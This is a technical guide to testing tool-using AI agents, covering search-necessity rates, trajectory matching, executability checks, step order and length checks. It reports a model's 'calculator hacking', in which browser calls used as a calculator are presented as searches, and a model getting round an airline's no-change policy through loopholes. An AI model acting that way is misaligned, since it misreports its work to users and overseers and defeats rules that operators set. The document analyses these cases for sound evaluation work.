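The museum runs all used a task that requires a look-up. Testing only on such tasks would reward an agent for searching every time. Anthropic faced this problem when building tests for web search in Claude.ai. The team wanted Claude to research thoroughly when a question called for it, but not to search for things it already knew. They therefore included questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions Claude can answer without one, such as who founded Apple. They revised both the prompts and the tests many times to find the right balance.

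A small invented example shows what goes wrong with one kind alone. Two agents each answer 100 questions, half of which need a search.

| Question | Agent that always searches: searched | Same agent: did not search | Selective agent: searched | Same agent: did not search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a search (50) | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Does not need a search (50) | 50 | 0 | 5 | 45 |

In a test of 100 questions, 50 of which need a search, an agent that always searches scores 100% on those 50 but only 50% overall. A more selective agent scores 90% on both. The overall score still depends on the mix of questions, and if 90 of the 100 needed a search, both agents would score 90%. Testers should therefore report separate rates for missed searches and unnecessary searches.

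Both rates depend on someone deciding which questions need a search. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, decided this separately for each model. They asked each model every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as unnecessary for that question if the model was right all ten times and as necessary otherwise. They then supplied a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, and recorded when the model called the tool.

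Their counts give the following rates. A perfect agent would score 100% in the "needed" columns and 0% in the others.

| Model | Arithmetic: called when needed | Arithmetic: called when not needed | TruthfulQA: called when needed | TruthfulQA: called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
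| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often on problems it could solve without it than on problems it could not. Qwen3-8B mostly erred by calling the calculator too often, but on TruthfulQA it skipped necessary searches more often than it ran unnecessary ones. No single correction, such as a prompt to search more, would help in both cases.

Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. These could often predict whether a model needed the tool, even when the model then acted otherwise, and the researchers attribute most of the errors to the step between recognising that the tool is needed and calling it. All four models are small. *Lost in Delegation* reports that GPT-5 generally searched more, as it should, for questions about events after its training data ended.

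This definition of need would fail on the museum task. A model that had memorised the €14 fee would answer correctly ten times out of ten, so the search would count as unnecessary, even though the user asked the agent to look the fee up and the fee can change. The definition suits arithmetic and settled facts. For anything that may have changed since training, the tester has to decide from the question's subject whether to label it as needing a search.

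The rate of missed searches also depends on the agent's instructions. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models that could choose when to use their providers' search tools. The prompt told them to search only for current information or obscure facts they did not know, and the paper warns that other instructions might give different results.

#### What unnecessary calls cost

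An unneeded search wastes time and money, and it can also make an answer worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with and without search, on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, had no proper answer, and the right response was to say so. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from about 55% to 48%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

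Xie and colleagues combine cost and quality in a measure called tokens per correctness. A question's cost is

*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*,

where *g* is the number of tokens that the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. Dividing the total cost by the number of correct responses gives the measure, and search doubled it on average, from 382 to 765. When the researchers raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions rose most with the first search and levelled off at about seven, while the cost of each correct response kept rising.

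Even a relevant search may not be worth making. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) proposes judging each call by whether the agent needed it, whether it helped and whether the benefit justified the resources it used. This is more informative than a fixed call limit, but the tester has to find out what the agent would have answered without the call.

An agent can also avoid calling an unneeded tool and still fail to answer correctly. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions in ten subjects, first without any tool and then with a tool from the same subject that could not help. For example, a model with a tool for looking up current weather might be asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99.4% of the questions correctly without a tool and 23.4% with one, although it called the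 tool in only 7.8% of trials. Asked to identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

On a test that checked only for unneeded calls, Flash-Lite would score 92%. Grok 4.1 Fast would score lower because it made calls in 16% of trials, yet it answered every question correctly. Adding a sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%. These results come from single-purpose tools, such as a weather look-up or a unit converter, not web search, but they show why a tester needs to check the answers to the "no search" questions as well as the calls.

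### Calculator hacking

OpenAI found much the same behaviour in ChatGPT as in Run D. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward during training in a way its developers did not intend.

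The company was testing a way to predict such behaviour before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. In outline:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
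3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an LLM judge counts how often each known kind occurs.
4. After the release, the same judge grades real replies, so that the team can compare the forecast with what happened.

The team had not yet developed the method when GPT-5.1 came out. A later audit with the method detected calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

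The method was much worse at predicting how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the forecast. The forecast implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

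To find the cause of their errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. This kept users' questions the same, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors, including this one, remained. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference between the system that generated the replayed replies and the one that served real users. Tools such as web search add another difficulty because their results change as the web does.

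A presence check accepts every case of calculator hacking, because the agent did call the tool. Checks on validity, success and the number of calls do not catch it either, because a sum is a valid query, the tool returns something, and one call is within any limit. If developers used a presence check as a reward in training, a search for "7 + 7" would receive the same reward as a real search, and an agent could learn to make such searches.

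A relevance check fails run D because a sum has nothing to do with a museum's prices. The check is less useful when the user's question involves arithmetic, because the sum is then relevant and the agent's fault is telling the user that it searched for the answer. To catch this, a tester has to compare the agent's description of its work with the query it sent. A simple rule that flags queries made up of digits and arithmetic signs would find the known form of the problem with little effort. It would also flag some harmless searches for part numbers, and it would miss an agent that typed "weather today" into the search tool during the museum task.

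Calculator hacking is also too rare for an ordinary test to find reliably. At 35.2 cases per 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs with questions that resemble ordinary use has about a 30% chance of including at least one case. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 8,500 runs. A smaller test would have to concentrate on the kinds of question that seem to provoke the behaviour.

### Calls that the log does not show

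The checks above work only if the log contains every call. Logs often omit some calls, especially when a provider runs the tool. Microsoft advises developers not to use five of its graders, including those for arguments and call success, on conversations that involve certain tools, such as Web Search, Bing Grounding and Code Interpreter, which runs code for the agent. The same graders support functions that developers define themselves.

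Subagents, which are agents that a main agent assigns part of a task, cause a similar problem. The main agent's log may contain only the question it handed over and the reply it received, while the searches are in the subagent's log. Microsoft's Agent Framework can extract each subagent's part of a run and grade it separately. Without a feature like this, a tester comparing an agent that delegates with one that works alone would undercount the delegating agent's searches.

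The test's own code can hide calls too. For three of its five models, *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* used two requests per question. In the first request, the model had the search tool available and answered in ordinary text. The second request, which had no tools, put that answer into a fixed format. A tester who kept only the log of the second request would conclude that the model never searched.

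Missing logs can cause a grader to fail a good run or pass a bad one. If a subagent looked up the museum's fee but its log is missing, the run fails the presence check even though the lookup happened. If the same subagent also used a banned tool, or made 40 searches against a limit of three, the run passes the checks for those violations because the calls aren't in the remaining logs. When part of a log is missing, the grader should return "unknown" for the affected checks instead of a pass or a fail.

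Before grading anything, a tester can check whether the log is missing calls. One way is to put a random number on a web page, give the agent the address and ask for the number. If the agent reports the right number but the log shows no call, the log is incomplete.

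## Comparing the whole sequence of calls with a reference

When a task takes several calls, a tester may want to check them together. One way is to write down an acceptable series of calls in advance, called a reference trajectory, and compare each run with it. For the Harbour Museum task, an obvious reference is web_search followed by fetch_page. However, this comparison could wrongly penalize Run G, which reached the right page by a different route.

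### Four ways to match

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers four kinds of comparison in its agentevals package:

- strict: the run has the same calls as the reference, in the same order;
- unordered: the run has the same calls, in any order;
- subset: the run has no calls beyond those in the reference;
- superset: the run has at least the calls in the reference, and may have others.

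Another invented run, run H, helps to tell them apart. The agent searches for the museum, searches again with better keywords, opens the museum's page and gives the same answer as in run A. The run should pass because the second search does no harm. The comparisons in the table use only tool names and count repeated calls, so one web_search in the reference matches only one search in the run.

| Run | Calls | Strict | Unordered | Subset | Superset | Should it pass? |
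|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | web_search, fetch_page | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| G | fetch_page | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| H | web_search, web_search, fetch_page | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Yes |

None of the four modes accepts all three runs. Subset mode also accepts run B, because an agent that makes no calls can't make any beyond those in the reference. Runs C and F pass in every mode despite their wrong answers, because they make the same calls as run A.

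LangChain's guide does not explain how repeated calls count. HexDocs' *Evaluating Agent Behavior*, which documents a similar library for the Elixir programming language, requires the "same count" of calls in its strict and unordered modes. A grader that ignored repeats would accept H in subset mode too, so it is worth testing the grader on an example like H before relying on it. Strict mode compares the two records message by message, ignoring only the wording, so two calls sent in one message would not match the same two calls sent separately.

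Differences in arguments cause more problems than repeated calls. By default, agentevals treats two calls as equal only if they use the same tool with exactly the same arguments, so a reworded search query can make a good run fail, as with Microsoft's argument check. Run A would fail in all four modes, even subset mode, because the agent's query would not appear in the reference.

PyPI's *AgentEvals*, the package's own page, describes several ways to loosen this. A tester can ignore arguments altogether, allow a call to have more or fewer arguments than the reference, or set a separate rule for each tool. For the museum task, separate rules work best:

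```python
evaluator = create_trajectory_match_evaluator(
    trajectory_match_mode="superset",
    tool_args_match_overrides={
        "web_search": lambda got, ref: "museum" in got["query"].lower(),
        "fetch_page": "exact",
    },
)
```

This accepts any search query that mentions a museum but requires the exact address of the museum's page. It still rejects run G, which made no search.

### Precision and recall of calls

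A pass or fail does not show how far a run was from the reference. For that, a tester can pair the run's calls with matching reference calls, using each call at most once. If *m* is the number of pairs, then

precision = *m* / (number of calls in the run),

recall = *m* / (number of calls in the reference).

Precision falls when the agent makes extra calls, and recall falls when it leaves out expected ones. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

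| Run | Matching calls | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 100% |
| G | 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% | 67% |
| H | 2 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/2 = 100% | 80% |

When repeats count, superset mode accepts the runs with 100% recall, and unordered mode accepts those with 100% on both measures. The tool-selection scores in the previous section counted distinct tools instead of calls, so H would get full marks on them.

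G has the lowest F1 of the three, although it found the answer with the fewest calls. The scores measure similarity to the reference, which is a good guide to quality only if the reference covers the good ways to reach the answer.

### The brittleness objection

Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of calls. Its engineers found such tests "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. In their example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench by finding what the company calls a better solution for the user. The engineers recommend grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took.

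According to the system card for Opus 4.5, in which Anthropic reports the model's test results, the airline's policy forbade changes to basic-economy bookings, and the test's designers expected the agent to refuse such requests. The model found two ways around the rule. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one, which it reasoned was not a "modification". The other was possible since passengers could change cabin class. The agent upgraded the customer to a class that allowed changes, changed the flight and, in some cases, moved the customer back down.

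This example only partly supports the objection. It shows that designers overlook routes, but τ²-bench mainly compares the final state of the airline's database with a target. The agent failed because it changed a booking that is unchanged in the target, so grading the result instead of the route would not have helped.

It is also debatable whether the agent should have passed. The customer got the flight they wanted, but the system card acknowledges that the model's behaviour conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. An airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody can change them would probably have preferred a refusal. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way of changing a ticket, the model stopped using the loopholes.

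Anthropic made a new version of the airline tasks that fixed the loopholes and other faults in the tasks and their grading. On the original version, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On the corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, so the faults had hidden a difference of about ten percentage points.

References can also be wrong. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a cleaned-up version of the Princeton leaderboard's test, keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Some of the discarded answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights when the policy did not allow it. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, announced a successor, *τ³-Bench* (March 2026), that corrects further mistakes in the expected actions.

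Brittle matching does more damage when developers use it as a reward in training, because the agent then learns to avoid valid sequences of calls. *TIER* (2026) reports that rewards based on a reference trajectory failed on tasks that combined more tool calls, because they penalised valid alternatives. It proposes "trajectory-invariant" rewards, which depend only on properties a program can verify, such as whether the calls ran and whether the answer was correct. Two valid runs then earn the same reward even if they use different tools or a different order.

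### Making the reference less rigid

The simplest way to avoid much of this brittleness while keeping a reference is to list only the steps the task requires. In the museum example, the agent does not have to search, but it has to open a page to read the fee because web_search returns no page text. If the reference contains only a fetch_page call on the museum's page, superset mode accepts A, G and H and rejects B and D. This reference would stop working if web_search began to return extracts from pages, because an agent could then read the fee without opening one.

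Deciding which steps are necessary takes care. In *CanvasAgent* (2026), an LLM judge grades agents that create and edit images. Its instructions are to accept any order of calls, but to give zero, with "no exceptions", to any run with exactly one tool call. In the museum task, that rule would fail run G because it efficiently used only one call.

Another remedy is to write several references and accept a run that matches any of them. This works for a task that can be done in two or three distinct ways, such as paying by card or by voucher. It works badly for search, because the agent may search once, twice or five times before opening a page, and strict matching would need a separate reference for each number of searches.

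#### Requiring order only where steps depend on each other

A reference can also fix the order of some steps and leave the rest free. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a graph of milestones, with an arrow from one milestone to another only where the order matters. The grader credits a milestone once the agent has completed everything that leads into it. Two independent look-ups can therefore come in either order, but an update that needs a customer number has to follow the call that retrieves that number.

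Shi and colleagues build these graphs without a reference trajectory. In outline:

1. A language model drafts several plans from the task description and the list of tools.
2. Code rejects any plan that names a tool that does not exist, contains a circular order or uses a value that no earlier step supplies.
3. The graph keeps the milestones and arrows that appear in more than half of the remaining plans.
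4. Code removes redundant arrows. If A must precede B and B must precede C, no separate arrow from A to C is needed.

The majority rule removes unusual steps, but it can also require a step just because most plans include it. If four of five plans for the museum task began with a search, the graph would include web_search and run G would fail again.

Shi and colleagues tested the full system on two benchmarks with four models. This system also grades each stage with code or an LLM judge and stops runs that look hopeless. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, their measure of how well the grader separates the models was 0.050 with the full system, compared with 0.027 when grading each trajectory as a whole. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses software-engineering tasks, the measure rose from 0.032 to 0.086. Stopping early cut the agents' steps by 17.7% on the first benchmark and 8.4% on the second.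 However, a wider gap between models is useful only if the grader ranks them correctly, and a grader that wrongly failed the route one model usually takes would also widen the gap.

*EnvFactory* (2026) keeps a full reference but gives it less weight. Its training reward is

*R* = *αR*_traj + (1 − *α*)*R*_state − *γP*_length,

where *R*_traj measures the match with the reference calls, *R*_state compares the final databases, *P*_length is a penalty for unnecessarily long runs, and *α* and *γ* are weights. A valid run in an unusual order loses part of its reward instead of all of it.

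### An LLM judge with a reference

An LLM judge can treat a reference as one example of a good run, and the agentevals package includes a prompt for this. In an example from its documentation, the judge accepts a weather look-up for "SF" when the reference uses "San Francisco". Exact matching would reject it.

In *CIPO*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used such a judge on a larger scale. They trained agents to choose between single tools and packaged sequences of tools, then tested them in six settings (three benchmarks, each with two language models). One of their two measures, Tool F1, compares the agent's calls with the reference and takes order into account. For the other, an LLM judge received the task, the reference, the agent's calls and their results, and the final answer. They instructed the judge in the prompt to treat the reference as only one possible path and to accept equivalent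 tools. The judge scored each run from 0 to 10. Scores of 7 or more counted as "yes" and scores from 4 to 6 as "partial", and both counted as success.

The two measures sometimes conflicted sharply. With Llama 3.1-8B on TRAJECT-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, an agent that looked up workflows from past tasks matched the reference more closely than one trained by standard reinforcement learning, with a Tool F1 of 46.4% against 43.4%. But according to the judge, it succeeded on less than half as many tasks, 15.7% against 33.9%.

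Li and colleagues ran the judge five times on the same 100 runs in each setting. For their own method, the standard deviation between repeats was about 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points. Repetition can show that a judge is consistent but can't reveal a mistake it makes every time, so the researchers added two stricter measures. The first used a different judge model and gave credit only for "yes". The second, used only on the Toolathlon benchmark, ran code to check whether the final state met the task's requirements. The third column below averages their published results for the two models on Toolathlon.

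| Training method | All settings: "yes" or "partial" | All settings: "yes" only | Toolathlon: "yes" or "partial" | Toolathlon: final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful runs | 22.9% | 16.3% | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, single tools only | 26.7% | 19.6% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with packaged sequences | 29.3% | 21.4% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| CIPO | 36.5% | 27.7% | 35.7% | 25.2% |

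All four columns rank the methods in the same order, which is good evidence that CIPO is better than the other three. But on Toolathlon, the lenient judge's success rates are about 8 to 10 points higher than those from the code that checks the final state. The final-state figures average three training runs, which might explain a little of the gap. Most of it probably comes from the judge's instructions, which were to assess the agent's strategy and overlook tool errors if the choice of tool was reasonable. Scores from such a judge can be used to compare agents, but they don't measure the share of tasks completed.

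### Finding out where a run went wrong

Low recall shows that the agent missed some expected calls but not why. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) divides recall into stages. It uses TRAJECT-Bench, whose requests typically need between three and more than ten calls, chosen from hundreds of tools. The researchers hid the tools behind a search function, so the agent had to find each tool before calling it. They then measured:

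- discovery recall, the share of reference tools that the agent's searches turned up;
- selection recall, the share of reference tools that the agent called;
- usage recall, the share of reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments;
- usage precision, the share of the agent's task-relevant calls that matched a reference call.

The study tested whether agents improve when they keep notes on earlier tasks. GPT-5.5 attempted 720 tasks under each of four conditions, with these results:

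| Notes available | Discovery recall | Selection recall | Usage recall | Usage precision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 50.5% | 68.1% |
| On failures | 81.0% | 73.9% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 71.0% |
| On successes | 78.7% | 72.2% | 70.5% | 56.2% | 72.2% |
| On both | 81.1% | 74.5% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 73.2% |

Without notes, the agent failed to find about a quarter of the tools it needed. It found but did not call another 7%, and wrong arguments lowered its score by only about two more points. Developers who saw only the usage recall of 66% might have worked on the arguments, even though fixing them would have helped little.

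One task was to provide a fact about the number 42, links to learning resources on diversity, and an example sentence with the word "excellent". The agent without notes made one broad search for tools and found only a dictionary. It did not search again, and it made up plausible links. Discovery recall shows that the agent never found the tools for the other two parts of the task. Catching the invented links would require a separate check on the answer.

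These measures still depend on a single reference, which here also determines which calls work. A tool in the reference returned its recorded result only if the agent supplied the right arguments, and every other tool returned an error. An agent therefore could not succeed with a different but equally good tool. This makes the score exact, but it removes the alternative routes that motivate the brittleness objection.

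*ParaAgent* (2026) uses a similar division in its training reward, giving a weight of 0.1 to finding the reference tools and 0.4 to running them successfully. The paper notes that these scores don't measure precision or whether the agent completed the task, so the reward also includes an LLM judge's verdict on the answer.

### Checking that each call could run

Some checks on the whole sequence need no reference. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each call in a run was possible when the agent made it. The tool must be available, the arguments must have the right form, and any earlier result or condition the call depends on must already exist. Code checks this by replaying the calls in order until one fails.

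If a run has *T* calls, its first-error depth *F* is the position of the first invalid call, or *T* + 1 if there is none. Rezaeian and colleagues derive three main scores from it:

- the trajectory executability rate is the share of runs with no invalid call;
- the area score is the average of (*F* − 1)/*T*, the fraction of each run that came before the first error;
- the recovery rate is the share of runs with an invalid call that still complete the task.

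In a run of five calls where the third is invalid, *F* is 3 and the area score is 2/5, or 40%.

The researchers compared four kinds of agent on three benchmarks, with three language models and 6,768 runs in total. These are the results for two of the models on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of multi-step tool use:

| Agent | GPT-5.4: no invalid call | GPT-5.4: task completed | Llama-4 Maverick: no invalid call | Llama-4 Maverick: task completed |
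|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides step by step | 69% | 61% | 37% | 27% |
| Writes a plan but need not follow it | 78% | 78% | 60% | 56% |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 47% | 94% | 5% | 74% |
| Follows a plan checked in advance | 94% | 94% | 88% | 79% |

With GPT-5.4, the agents with checked and unchecked plans completed the same number of tasks, but the agent with unchecked plans made an invalid call in more than half of its runs. A test of the outcome alone would miss this difference. With Llama-4 Maverick and unchecked plans, 148 runs succeeded, 138 of them after an invalid call.

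On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, however, Rezaeian and colleagues found no consistent advantage from checking the plan, possibly because a customer's replies can make the plan outdated.

How much an invalid call matters depends on the tool. Suppose an agent tries to delete a contact without the required identifier and gets an error. If it then looks up the identifier and tries again, it has lost little time. A failed call to a payment system may cost money or require a person to fix it. For a search agent, the equivalent is often a dead link, which is rarely worth penalizing.

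Among the museum runs, this method accepts A, G and H because it does not require a particular sequence of calls. It rejects B because Rezaeian and colleagues count a run with no calls as invalid when the task needs a tool. But it also accepts D, because a search for "7 + 7" runs without an error, so the method needs an added relevance check.

### When order matters

Order matters when an earlier step gives the agent permission for a later one, or when the later step is hard to undo. For example, if an agent pays a refund before verifying the customer's identity, the money may go to the wrong person. The final state may look the same in either order, with a verified customer and a completed refund, so the tester has to examine the sequence.

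Anthropic's example test for a refund agent requires a call for each of these steps but does not specify their order. A grader that only looked for the calls would accept an agent that paid first. The missing condition takes a few lines of code:

```python
def comes_before(calls, first, later):
    names = [c.name for c in calls]
    if later not in names:
        return True
    return first in names and names.index(first) < names.index(later)

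comes_before(run.calls, "verify_identity", "process_refund")
```

This check accepts a run without a refund, because an agent that rightly refuses a refund has broken no rule. It also allows other calls before, between and after the two steps, which strict mode would not. A full version would also check that the verification succeeded and was for the same customer.

Banking tasks have longer chains of calls. In one type of task in τ³-bench, the agent has to find the bank's policy on disputed payments, freeze the customer's card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The benchmark grades the changes in the bank's database, so an agent could do the steps in the wrong order and still pass unless the records show when each change took place.

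Partial credit for making the right calls in the wrong order suits few of these tasks. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator*, a guide to a grader in another agent library, includes an example rubric that awards half marks for this. That is too generous if the agent paid a refund before verifying the customer, and too harsh if it looked up two independent facts in reverse order. Another of the guide's rubrics requires the agent to authenticate the user, validate the input, process the request and log the action. It gives full marks for all four steps in order and none if a step is missing, but does not specify a score for all four in the wrong order, so the judge would have to decide how to score an agent that processed the request before authenticating the user.

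The order of most searches does not matter. An agent comparing the entry fees of two museums can look up either first, because reading a page changes nothing and neither search needs the other's result. But some searches depend on earlier ones. To find the age of the Harbour Museum's director, an agent normally has to find the director's name first. If it starts by searching for a named person's age, it must already have had the name, perhaps from its training data. The tester should then check whether that person is still the director, instead of failing the run for skipping a step.

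## Length checks on the answer

The first version of the Harbour Museum test requires a final answer of at least eight words. This is a minimum, the most common kind of length check. If *L* is the length of an answer in some unit, then

- a minimum requires *L* ≥ *m*;
- a maximum requires *L* ≤ *M*;
- a range requires *m* ≤ *L* ≤ *M*, and an exact length is a range with *m* = *M*.

Code can apply any of these in one line, but the tester first has to decide what to count.

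### What counts as a word

Suppose the agent in run A formats its answer as a list, with the source as a link:

```
- Adult entry costs **€14** since 1 March 2026.
- Source: [Harbour Museum](harbourmuseum.example)
```

| What the tester counts | Words | Characters | Full stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw text with all its markup | 13 | 97 | 2 |
| The displayed text, without bullets or the hidden address | 11 | 64 | 1 |
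| The displayed text without the source line | 8 | 41 | 1 |

A "word" here is anything between two spaces or line breaks. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, applying Python's `split()` to the complete output. The hyphen at the start of each list item therefore counts as a word. The link's address adds no words, because no space separates it from the link's text, but it would add one if the agent wrote it out after a space. A counter that splits at punctuation would count two words in harbourmuseum.example and perhaps a dozen in a long address. Hugging Face offers a word counter that by default counts most punctuation marks as separate words, so run E's "€14, since 1 March 2026" has six words instead of five.

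A program that counts sentences by their full stops finds an extra one inside the web address. Each family of models divides text into tokens differently, so token counts suit a limit on cost better than a limit meant for readers. Chinese has no spaces between words, so `split()` may count a whole sentence as one word. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test of length instructions, counts words in English and characters in Chinese.

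These choices can decide whether an answer passes. The any-agent tutorial, *Your First Agent Evaluation*, requires more than 50 characters, so the museum answer passes only if its source line is counted. For search agents, it is usually best to remove markup and web addresses before counting. Otherwise, a long link can push a poor answer over a minimum length, and a maximum length penalises the agent for citing its sources.

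The tutorial recommends using code rather than an LLM judge to check anything countable. Its example is a ten-word limit, which a judge may apply to the whole answer one time and only to the film description another time.

### What a minimum and a maximum can catch

A minimum word count catches obviously broken output, such as an empty answer, one that stops at "Adult entry costs" (three words), or the refusal "I cannot help with that" (five words). It misses an answer that breaks off later. The harness's record of why the model stopped is better evidence that an answer was cut off.

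The eight-word minimum gets all three of these museum runs wrong:

| Run | Final answer | Words | Eight-word minimum | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | "Adult entry has cost €12 since the spring of 2023" | 10 | Pass | No |
| E | "€14, since 1 March 2026" | 5 | Fail | Yes |
| F | "Adult entry is no longer €14 as of 1 March 2026; it is now €12" | 15 | Pass | No |

Changing the minimum length would not help because C and F are both longer than E. Any minimum that accepts E also accepts these two wrong answers. Rejecting them while accepting E requires a check on the answer's content.

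A maximum length is useful when time or space is short, as with a spoken reply, a text message or a field in a form. Concision was one of the first things Anthropic tested in Claude Code, its coding agent. A maximum also limits an agent that tries to include the right price by listing every price it found. But an empty answer meets any maximum, so a tester who sets one needs a minimum too.

### Setting the bar from good answers

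Instead of picking a round number, a tester can collect answers that people have judged good and look at their lengths. Suppose ten good answers to the museum task, including run E's, have these lengths in words:

5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 19, 34

The tester also has two refusals that should fail, because the fee could be found. One is the five-word refusal above, and the other has 12 words: "I'm sorry, but I was unable to find the current entry fee."

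| Minimum | Good answers rejected | Five-word refusal | Twelve-word refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 0 of 10 | Pass | Pass |
| 6 words | 1 of 10 | Fail | Pass |
| 8 words | 2 of 10 | Fail | Pass |
| 10 words | 4 of 10 | Fail | Pass |
| 13 words | 6 of 10 | Fail | Fail |

No minimum length separates the refusals from the good answers. A tester would do better to set a minimum of two or three words, which catches empty and badly broken output, and to identify refusals by their content.

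A length cutoff based on the mean works badly here. The mean is 13.1 words and the standard deviation is about 8, so a cutoff two standard deviations below the mean would be negative. Lengths are often skewed like this because an answer can be much longer than usual but not much shorter.

Even a minimum equal to the length of the shortest good answer will reject some good answers later. Suppose ten good answers set the minimum, and the same agent then gives an eleventh on the same task. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the shortest, so the new one has a 1/11 chance of falling below the minimum, or about 9% (slightly less if ties are possible). With *n* good answers the risk is 1/(*n* + 1), so reducing the risk to 1% takes 99 good answers. A maximum set at the longest answer carries the same risk, so a range of 5 to 34 words would reject up to 18% of later good answers. Leaving a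 margin at both ends is safer.

#### Bars that the task does not state

The museum task asks for a fee and a date but does not mention the eight-word requirement. The agent in run E did what the user asked and failed a check it could not have known about. Anthropic's rule is that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader checks only one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

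The any-agent tutorial has the same flaw. Its prompt asks for a "very brief" description of the film and does not mention the 50-character minimum. Most answers will be long enough, so the flaw may never cause a failed check.

Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution for each task, which is a known good answer that passes every grader. A tester who tried "€14, since 1 March 2026" as the reference solution would have discovered the problem before testing any agent. The tester could then either drop the minimum length or state it in the task. If the task said "answer in at least eight words", it would be fair to fail run E.

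### Benchmarks for length instructions

When a task states a length, the length check also measures how well the model follows instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind, which uses instructions that a short program can verify. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, such as "answer with at least / around / at most *N* words". A model passes a prompt only if it follows every instruction in it. GPT-4 passed 76.9% of the prompts in 2023.

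IFEval gives each response a strict score, based on the response as written, and a loose score. The loose score checks eight versions of the response, with and without Markdown asterisks, the first line and the last line, and counts the response as passing if any version passes. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also hide a real violation. Suppose the limit is eight words and the agent puts that opening on a line above run A's sentence. The user receives 12 words, but the loose score still counts the limit as met. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the loose score as a supplement.

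IFEval no longer separates good models. By June 2026, the highest score among the 64 models listed by LLM Stats was 95.0%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types, and released IFBench with 58 new ones. These include a word-count range, a minimum number of different words, and sentences that each exceed the previous one by a fixed number of words. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

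The new instructions were also meant to be hard, so that drop does not prove overfitting by itself. One training experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained models on the same types of instruction as the test but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the numbers in the test. A model can apparently learn to obey "at most 30 sentences" without fully learning to obey "at most 10".

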